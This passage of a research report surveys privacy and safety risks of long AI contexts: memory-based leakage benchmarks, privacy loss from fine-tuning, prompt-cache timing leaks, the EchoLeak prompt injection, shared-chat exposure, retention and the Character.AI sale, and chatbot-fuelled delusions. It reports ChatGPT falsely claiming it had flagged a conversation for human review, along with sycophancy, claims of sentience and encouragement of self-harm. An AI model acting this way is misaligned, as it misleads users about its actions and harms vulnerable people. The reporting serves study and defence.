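- three memories that point to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, a religion or financial distress
- an ordinary request from someone else about travel, meals or a work schedule

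The model under test wrote five replies on the user's behalf. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each reply without seeing the memories and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Some guesses would be right by luck or because of the harmless memories, so the researchers repeated everything without the three sensitive memories and subtracted that result:

leakage = share of cases guessed with the sensitive memories − share guessed without them.

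A case counted if any of the five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The researchers excluded combinations where the task required the model to act on a need stated in the sensitive memories. They also tried a prompt that told the model not to overshare.

| Model | Stated outright, ordinary prompt | First guess correct, ordinary prompt | Stated outright, privacy prompt | First guess correct, privacy prompt |
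|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the privacy prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, so a test that searched its replies for the sensitive word would have found no leaks. But the first guess was still right in 21% of cases after the subtraction, and one of the three guesses was right in 25%. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced outright statements of the attribute from 18% to 5% of cases, but reduced correct first guesses only from 42% to 35%.

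Removing the condition's name from the memories did not help either. With the privacy prompt, the guesser did as well when the memories listed only a diabetic user's supplies as when they also named the disease. It did worse when the memories only stated the condition, perhaps because concrete details give the model more to act on.

A word list determines whether a reply counts as stating a private attribute or only hinting at it, and some of the "hints" are fairly obvious. For example, a reply that mentions carrying insulin on a flight counts as a hint because the list for diabetes does not include "insulin". The guesser was also told to look for private attributes, which most hotel clerks and event organisers do not do.

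Some of these replies may not have been mistakes. A request for a halal meal reveals a good deal about the person who makes it, but that person may well want the meal. The figures from Huang, Fu and colleagues therefore include some help that users would have approved, although the users were not given the choice. The researchers recommend meeting the need without giving the reason, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator, and checking with the user when that isn't possible.

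Asking a model directly for a secret is not an adequate test for leakage. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a model's refusal to reveal a secret does not show that the secret is safe.

### Facts that become private in combination

In *InferPriv*, the sensitive facts were already in the memories. In other cases, no single memory is sensitive, but a model can infer a sensitive fact by combining several. A user might ask an assistant to note the date of an appointment, mention a booking code a week later, and then paste in a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these messages reveal that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that day. If the user then asks for a packing list to send to a friend, the assistant might put the counselling, clinic and date in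 the heading.

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 synthetic cases of this kind in a benchmark called MemJoin. Three models checked that no single session gave the secret away, and at least two of them had to recover it from the full history. The researchers then passed the sessions through six memory systems, which store records and retrieve up to five of them for a later task. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, wrote the reply, instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need.

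A reply counted as a disclosure only if it linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. A case counted if at least two of three replies did so. By this strict standard, the model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, in 22.9% when it received the full history instead, and in none when it received no history.

The memory system LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, partly because it lost information. All three facts reached the model in only 60% of LangMem's trials, compared with 100% for A-Mem, which had the highest rate. When all three facts reached the model, it disclosed the secret about equally often with both systems, in 13.8% and 14.4% of replies. An organisation that compares memory systems by their disclosure rates could therefore easily mistake poor recall for good privacy.

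A-Mem delivered all three facts every time and still led to fewer disclosures than the full history, so lost facts can't be the whole explanation. The links between the facts also matter. To test this, Yang and colleagues took 207 cases and replaced the names and identifiers that records shared with a different label in each record. The service, place and date stayed visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with a system called MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the full history. A filter that checks each memory separately for sensitive content would flag nothing before or after the change.

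Memory systems can also create leaks. In 15 of the 40 cases where A-Mem led to disclosure, the full history had not. Some of these may be due to chance, since a single reply can push a case over the threshold, but a system that links related records may also make some of the connections for the model.

The replies were not very good, which limits how far the results apply. Qwen3.5 9B met the task's requirements in only 14% to 20% of cases with the six systems. Other models of up to 31 billion parameters disclosed secrets in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases, and the models that did the tasks better did not consistently disclose secrets less often. The researchers have not tested the largest commercial models or had people systematically check the automatic grading.

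### Harmless training that weakens privacy

Many companies fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, before deploying it. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this can also make the model more likely to reveal information it should withhold, even when the examples contain no breach of privacy.

Researchers trained copies of six models on 3,000 invented office tasks. In one version of the data, the assistant looked through emails and files without asking whenever they seemed useful. In the other, it solved the same tasks equally well but asked for permission first. They then tested both copies of each model on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an agent must choose whether to share something. Accuracy fell by an average of 70% of its original value after training on the first version, and by less than 1.5% after training on the second.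 Training on the first version had apparently taught the models that they were free to use any information they could access.

On *CIMemories*, where models write a message instead of choosing an option, the average fall was only 15%. The larger figure may therefore overstate the fall in real correspondence.

Training on ordinary data had milder effects. In two OpenAI models, customer support conversations reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by 17% and 19%, and conversations about feelings reduced it by 20% and 24%. Code that printed its internal variables reduced it by similar amounts, although the code contained no personal information. Primary school mathematics problems had almost no effect. The models trained on support and emotional conversations still scored within 2% of their original results on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks. A company that checked only whether its customer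 service model refused harmful requests would therefore have missed the drop in PrivacyLens accuracy.

The researchers also tried to produce the same effect without training, by putting 32 to 256 examples of the overeager assistant in the context. They found no statistically significant loss of privacy on either benchmark. The coding sessions suggested that in-context learning can change a model's tone, but this result is some evidence that a long history of using personal data freely is not enough to make a model less careful with it. A null result can't exclude a small effect, though.

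### Length or more private data?

A longer context can increase leaks in two ways. It can hold more private details, and it can change the chance that the model reveals any one of them. Roughly,

expected leaks per message = number of details that don't belong × average chance of revealing each.

There is good evidence that the first factor matters. In a further test with five profiles, Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 a fixed number of details that it needed and gradually added details that it should withhold. Violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same. The input also grew, so the test doesn't strictly separate the two factors. But a full profile takes up less than 1% of GPT-5's 400,000-token window, so attention dilution is an unlikely cause. The cases in *InferPriv* and MemJoin are also short, with 30 memories in the former and four or five short exchanges in the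 latter.

The amount of data matters even more because facts can be combined. Thirty facts can form 4,060 groups of three, while 147 facts can form 518,665. Nearly all of these groups reveal nothing, but nobody can check them all when deciding what to store, and a fact added next year may complete a group that does reveal something.

The effect of length on the second factor is unclear because none of these studies measured how disclosure changes when harmless text is added to the same private facts. A model might disclose less because it overlooks a private detail among 200,000 tokens of other material. It might also disclose more if it stops following the deployer's instruction to keep such details out of messages, as some models stopped following format instructions after long coding sessions.

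Models are likely to overlook fewer private details in long contexts, which will reduce the protection that such oversights provide. GPT-6 Astra can already retrieve a specific passage from nearly a million tokens with few errors, so a detail someone mentioned in March may be as available to the model in November as one mentioned that morning. Keeping a detail out of a response will then depend on the model's judgement, or on memory controls that keep it out of the context.

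## Who else can get at the data in a context?

Other people may be able to reach a private detail even if the model never puts it in the wrong message. The text in a context passes through the systems of at least one company, often two or three, and some of these companies keep copies. Outsiders can get at the text in a few technical ways, such as tricking an assistant into passing it on. But several of the biggest cases of 2025 and 2026 involved no break-in. Users accidentally made their own chats public, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that people had deleted, and a bankrupt chatbot company put its users' conversations up for sale.

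### From upload to deletion

Suppose an insurance company employee uploads a customer's 300-page claim file, including medical reports and bank details, to an AI assistant. A software company runs the assistant and sends each request to a model provider. There are eight points at which other people could read the file or learn something about it before the last copy disappears.

| Point | Who else might reach the data |
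|---|---|
| The application | The software company's staff, colleagues with access to the same workspace, and outsiders who plant instructions in text the assistant reads |
| The provider's servers | Provider staff with access to the systems, or anyone who breaks into them |
| A shared cache | Other customers, who might learn that someone has sent a particular text |
| Logs | Staff or outside reviewers who read stored conversations |
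| Persistent memory | The recipients of later messages, if the assistant uses facts it saved from the file |
| A shared link | Anyone who receives the link or finds it |
| A court case | The opposing side, if a judge orders disclosure |
| A sale of either company | The new owner |

Deleting the file in one place may leave copies elsewhere. If the employee removes it from the application, the text may remain in the provider's logs for weeks, and any facts in persistent memory may remain until someone deletes them separately.

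Users may not know who reads the logs of their conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### Instructions planted in a document

The insurer's assistant may also read emails and web pages that strangers wrote. A model receives its instructions and its working material as one sequence, so an outsider can plant text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as an instruction to pass on other data in its context. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The outsider doesn't need access to the claim file, because the assistant already has it.

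Researchers at the firm Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. EchoLeak could have let an attacker obtain sensitive data without the user doing anything. Windows Central reports that the researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

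Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, as SecurityWeek notes. This was convenient, but it also shows how little control customers had. For about four months, their protection depended on nobody else finding the flaw, which they didn't know existed.

Ordinary access permissions offer limited protection here. They determine whether the employee may open a file, but a stranger's email can influence what the assistant does with a file the employee is allowed to open. The researchers argued that an email from outside should not be able to interact with privileged data at all.

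Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says the general danger comes from combining private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An assistant that lacks any one of these can't leak data to an outsider this way. An assistant that summarises a claim file and has no access to outside text is therefore much safer than one that also reads the inbox and sends replies.

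The number of ways an attacker can reach private data grows faster than the number of connected sources. If an assistant can read five private sources and five that outsiders can write to, there are 25 pairs in which an instruction planted in an outside source could reach private data. With ten of each, there are 100. These pairs aren't equally dangerous, but a deployer who approves each new connection separately could easily overlook how many it adds.

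Long sessions make this worse because text stays in the context after the model has used it. An agent might read an unvetted web page containing planted text in the morning and open the payroll in the afternoon. Neither step looks risky by itself, but together they put the planted text and the salaries in the same context. Starting a new session between the two tasks would separate them, unless the agent's notes or persistent memory carried the planted text across.

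### What a fast reply can reveal

A model has to process its whole input before it can answer, which takes time and money when the input is a 300-page file. Many providers therefore keep the intermediate results in a prompt cache. When another request begins with the same text, the provider reuses the stored results, so the reply starts sooner and costs less. This works because tokens attend only to earlier ones, so the results for the opening of a text are the same whatever follows. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives a 90% discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models.

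If all customers share one cache, one customer can infer from an unusually fast reply that another has recently sent a text with the same opening. For example, someone with a leaked copy of a confidential contract might be able to confirm that another customer was working on it.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for random text the provider had just processed with those for new random text. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers in different organisations.

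The researchers used a score called average precision to measure how well response times distinguished cached text from new text. In their tests, guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Most services scored around 0.8. Scores fell to the level of guessing for very short inputs, but were fairly high and stable from about 1,000 tokens upwards. A long file is therefore more exposed than a one-line question, but a 300-page file may be no more exposed than a three-page one.

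This leak is limited because the match has to start at the first token, so an outsider can confirm a guess but can't directly read another customer's file. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown text and could not do so in practice, but they warn that standard forms with a few private blanks might be easier to guess. In the insurer's case, the assistant's system prompt would normally come before the file, so an outsider would have to match that too.

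If each customer has a separate cache, a request can reuse only that customer's text, so other customers' files no longer affect how quickly the reply arrives. This sacrifices little speed, because different customers rarely send long texts with identical openings. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as ending sharing between organisations. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models that the researchers tested already had a separate cache for each organisation. Colleagues in the same organisation still share a cache, so a company that needs to keep departments apart may want to register them as separate organisations.

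Separation works only if the provider can tell customers apart. Fahey tested this in November and December 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its users access to models from many providers. By default, OpenRouter sends requests through its own accounts, so all its users look like one organisation to the provider. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches apart when customers contacted them directly, but not when the requests went through OpenRouter.

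With Groq, every test request from a second user drew on the first user's cached text. With OpenAI, only 4.8% did. That is below the study's threshold for detecting sharing, but the test texts were long strings of random letters, so even a few matches are hard to attribute to coincidence. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider accounts.

Fahey tested one model per provider, but the weakness isn't specific to OpenRouter. If the software company in the example sends all its clients' files through one account, the provider may treat rival insurers as members of the same organisation. The insurer would have to ask the software company about this, because it could not find out from the provider's terms.

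### Shared chats in search results

Many chatbots let users share a conversation through a link. In 2025, ChatGPT also let users make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such chats on Google, and OpenAI removed the option on 31 July, according to The Washington Times (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reports that some of the chats contained evaluations of job applicants, mental health disclosures or proprietary software code.

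The users had chosen this option, and a disclaimer told them that their chats could appear in search results (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, still concluded that the feature created too many opportunities for accidental sharing, in a statement quoted in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is* (Willison, 2025). Chats with xAI's Grok turned up on Google the following month.

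Shared chats appeared in search results again in July 2026, when Reddit users found Claude conversations on Google. At least 200 were listed, some containing résumés and health details, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, reports that Anthropic said it had not given search engines a list of chats and that links became discoverable only after users posted them publicly. Unshared chats were unaffected.

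The warning on Claude's share button said that anyone with the link could view the chat but did not mention search engines, according to InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026). ChatGPT's more explicit warning had not prevented the same mistake a year earlier, so better wording is unlikely to be enough. Providers could make sharing safer by asking search engines to leave out all shared chats by default.

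The links soon disappeared from Google, but people had already copied and circulated many of the conversations. Similar results had appeared in Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Long chats carry an extra risk because someone who shares one for its latest answer may have forgotten what they typed near the beginning.

### Retention terms and the New York Times case

Providers usually promise to delete data after a set period. These periods sound alike but start at different times, and some services store no data. The table shows OpenAI's terms as set out in its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The last column concerns a court order that temporarily overrode some of these terms. The API is the interface through which developers send requests to a model.

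| Service | When OpenAI deletes the text | Did the 2025 order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Within 30 days after the user deletes the chat or leaves it unsaved | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Within 30 days after deletion, with the customer's administrators deciding how long to keep chats | No |
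| API | From logs after 30 days, with other storage depending on the features and settings the customer uses | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI does not store it | No |

For consumers, the 30 days begin when they delete a chat, so someone who never deletes anything may leave years of conversations on OpenAI's servers. The period for API logs doesn't depend on anyone deleting them, although the software company may keep its own copy for much longer. OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, while consumers have to check their settings.

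All the terms except zero data retention have an exception for legal duties. One such duty arose from a lawsuit that the New York Times filed in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats. Users who had no part in the dispute could no longer count on their deleted chats disappearing within 30 days.

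An order to preserve data doesn't by itself require a company to hand it over. OpenAI said it kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and it fought the order as an overreach. The court at first refused to reconsider, but in October it approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

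OpenAI still had to keep the data it had preserved before that date, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In its own update that month, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September 2025.

The publishers suing OpenAI over copyright first asked for 120 million chat logs, then accepted 20 million, which OpenAI handed over in December 2025, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. The sample reportedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of having deleted other conversation logs.

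Whether OpenAI had to preserve a company's data in June 2025 depended on the company's contract. OpenAI would never have stored a claim file sent under a zero-retention agreement, but it could have been required to preserve the same file sent to the same model under a different contract. Zero retention at the provider doesn't cover copies in the application, which a court could order the software company to preserve.

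### The sale of Character.AI

A company's promises about data can also become harder to keep when the company fails. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Customers typically spend two hours a day on the platform, so some of those histories must be very long.

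The chats were also unusually intimate. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes to characters that posed as therapists or doctors. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and Character.AI had given some users risk scores, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

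Users had reason to believe that none of this would be sold. The company's privacy policy stated "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and the chatbot told users who asked that their conversations were confidential. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the bankruptcy office of the US Department of Justice described the policy as "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. A model's assurance about privacy is only generated text and can contradict the terms that apply.

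The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), it offered $10 million in cash, and the agreement put no limits on how it could use the data or pass it on. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chats would move without further consent from users and that Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

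On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms, arguing that bankruptcy does not free a company from privacy law. They said any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions to protect users. The court also ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

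Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, Character.AI announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company disputes that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running and needs the data so that people can still use their accounts and chat histories. It also says no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer.

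Excluding those accounts meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, at least for minors who gave their real age. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but its announcement contains no specific limits on using or reselling adults' chats. The court can still impose such limits. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

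## What do long conversations do to users, and what wider social effects follow?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicide. ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates those safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

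Independent researchers have since measured this effect in a newer model. The effects of long conversations on people are harder to establish. Some users have developed delusions while talking to a chatbot for hundreds of hours, but nobody can tell from their transcripts how many would have become ill anyway. Most claims about wider social effects are still conjecture. But researchers have found that stored memories make many models more agreeable, that a chatbot with a hidden political instruction barely changed its users' opinions, and that models can identify people from scattered posts.

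### What OpenAI changed

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the update with the August version. In real traffic, replies that fell short of the company's guidelines became an estimated 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and about self-harm, and about 80% less common in conversations that showed emotional reliance on the chatbot.

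Clinicians who rated replies in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than from the older GPT-4o. This is a smaller gain, though it was measured against a different baseline. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so any precise score for these conversations is partly a matter of opinion.

OpenAI built a new test of long conversations from realistic cases that it expected to be difficult, and it estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. If that figure applies to single replies and errors are independent, a 5% failure rate gives a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one bad reply among 50. Ordinary conversations should go much better because they should be easier than the test cases.

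A further update dealt with risk that becomes clear only gradually. A request that looks ordinary can mean something else if the user showed signs of distress an hour earlier, or in another chat the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they are only for serious safety concerns, but they still add highly sensitive information to the private data the company holds.

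In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the share of safe replies rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% gain could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so readers can't tell from it how often the model still fails. The gains suggest that the earlier models failed to take into account much of what users had already said.

### A million words with ChatGPT

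The case of Allan Brooks shows how a long conversation can lead a user into delusion when nothing interrupts it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new form of mathematics, Futurism reports. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation lasted 300 hours, and he was paranoid for about three weeks. Spread evenly over a month, 300 hours would be ten hours a day.

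*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts with his permission. Steven Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, which suggests that the company could have detected the problem as it happened.

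When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It falsely replied that it had done so, that it had raised several critical flags and that people would review the case. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he explained again, the team sent a general message about errors in chatbot answers.

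A million words is about 1.3 to 1.7 million tokens, more than OpenAI's models of late 2026 can take at once, so ChatGPT could have had only part of the history in its context at any time. Stored memories or Brooks's own messages must have carried the story forward. Limiting the length of a single chat may therefore do little to prevent such cases if the user brings the same beliefs to the next chat.

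### What 19 users' chat logs contain

One transcript can't show which behaviours are typical. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories about things such as faster-than-light travel, and about half had long discussions about whether the chatbot was sentient.

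The researchers defined 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. They drew the codes from their reading of the logs and from clinical questionnaires, then revised them over three rounds of labelling. Gemini 3 Flash applied the final codes to every message.

Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human labellers for 78% of a sample of 560 messages. Two researchers also checked every message that Gemini flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. The other rates are approximate because the flags behind them were not all checked.

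Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The study reports sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. However, its definition is broad and includes summarising the user's point to show understanding, as a good listener would.

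The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within its next few messages in 56% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. After a user expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The study's introduction and chart give the rate at which it encouraged violence as a third, but the main text gives 17%, perhaps through a mix-up with the rate at which it discouraged violence. Either rate is alarming, although both are based on only 82 messages.

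Romance and claims of sentience tended to appear together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely, on the study's measure, to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient.

Moore and colleagues report that conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The calculation compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations, so the result shows only that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 still to come, whatever it contains, while one halfway through a conversation of 20 has ten. Romance may prolong conversations, or romantic messages may tend to appear only once a conversation is already long.

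The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was 82, so a small number of very long conversations held a large share of the text. The users also found ways to connect separate chats. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many conversations and kept refining it. Persistent memory can similarly connect separate chats without any effort from the user.

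### Newer models in the same conversations

The logs show how past chatbots behaved, mostly GPT-4o. To test newer models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 677 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each, drawn from the logs of 18 users and totalling 12,591 messages. Only 589 of the histories are distinct, because some are used to test more than one behaviour.

A model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. For the following message, the researchers returned to the original transcript, so the model's reply never influenced the rest of the conversation. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed one of 16 behaviours. Each column below uses the histories the researchers chose for that behaviour.

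| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Implied it was sentient | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
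| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

All the newer models did better than the original chatbots on the first three behaviours, but this comparison overstates the improvement. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. Part of that drop may also have occurred because the test lacked ChatGPT's system prompts and stored memories.

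Comparing GPT-5.4 with the repeated GPT-4o run is fairer because both models received the same messages under the same conditions. The rate of endorsed delusions fell from 36.7% for GPT-4o to 1.2% for GPT-5.4. Other companies' models had not improved as much, and size and release date were poor predictors of a model's behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3.5 9B rarely endorsed a delusion, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests.

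Extra reasoning before replying made little difference. When a larger Qwen model reasoned at length, it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

The most direct test of length used GPT-5.4. With the standard excerpts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts. When the researchers also included the 350 messages that came before each excerpt, the rate rose to 41.1%. At the excerpts' average message length, 350 messages are about 50,000 words, which would fill less than a tenth of a million-token window.

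In-context learning could explain this, because the added messages contain many bad replies for the model to imitate. Moore and colleagues therefore adjusted for how often each behaviour had already appeared in the earlier replies. Every 100 extra messages still raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and claims of friendship, romance or a special bond by about 6, and lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4. Sycophancy and help with harmful acts did not clearly change. The remaining effect could come from length or from the user's messages, which the adjustment doesn't cover. An effect of the user's messages would fit the Assistant Axis study's earlier finding that emotional disclosure moves a model away from its usual persona.

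Brooks's escape from his delusion may be an example of the same effect. Google's Gemini helped him break free, yet in *DelusionEval* Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions 59.8% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. Gemini may have helped him mainly because it hadn't taken part in the preceding weeks of conversation. This is a guess from one case, but researchers could test it by giving the same model a user's latest claim with and without the conversation history.

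### Did the conversations cause the delusions?

None of this shows that long conversations make healthy people ill. The 19 users came forward, many through a support group, because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Because of this selection, the study's rates can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm their users.

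OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change as its methods improve. They count signs of illness, including in people who would have been unwell anyway, so they don't measure how much illness the chatbot added.

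Long conversations could be a symptom of a user's worsening mental state as well as a cause of it. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, have grand ideas and want to talk about them all night. Because a chatbot is always available, the episode would produce a very long transcript even if the replies did no harm. But a chatbot that praises every idea may also turn a passing enthusiasm into a conviction, which then gives the person more to talk about. Both can be true of the same person, and a transcript alone isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

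*DelusionEval* held the user's messages fixed and found that GPT-5.4's replies got worse with more history, so the change came from the model and not from the user's condition. No user read these replies, so their effect on people is unknown. Researchers could not ethically test this by encouraging delusions in volunteers, but if a provider shared its records, they could compare the later health of similar users who happened to receive different versions of a model. Moore and colleagues have called on companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases.

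### Memory and agreement

Most users will never have a delusion, but many will ask a chatbot whether they were right in an argument. If the chatbot agrees more readily as it learns more about them, long use could have small effects on a great many people.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, producing an average of about 34,000 tokens each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

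Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that summarised them. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
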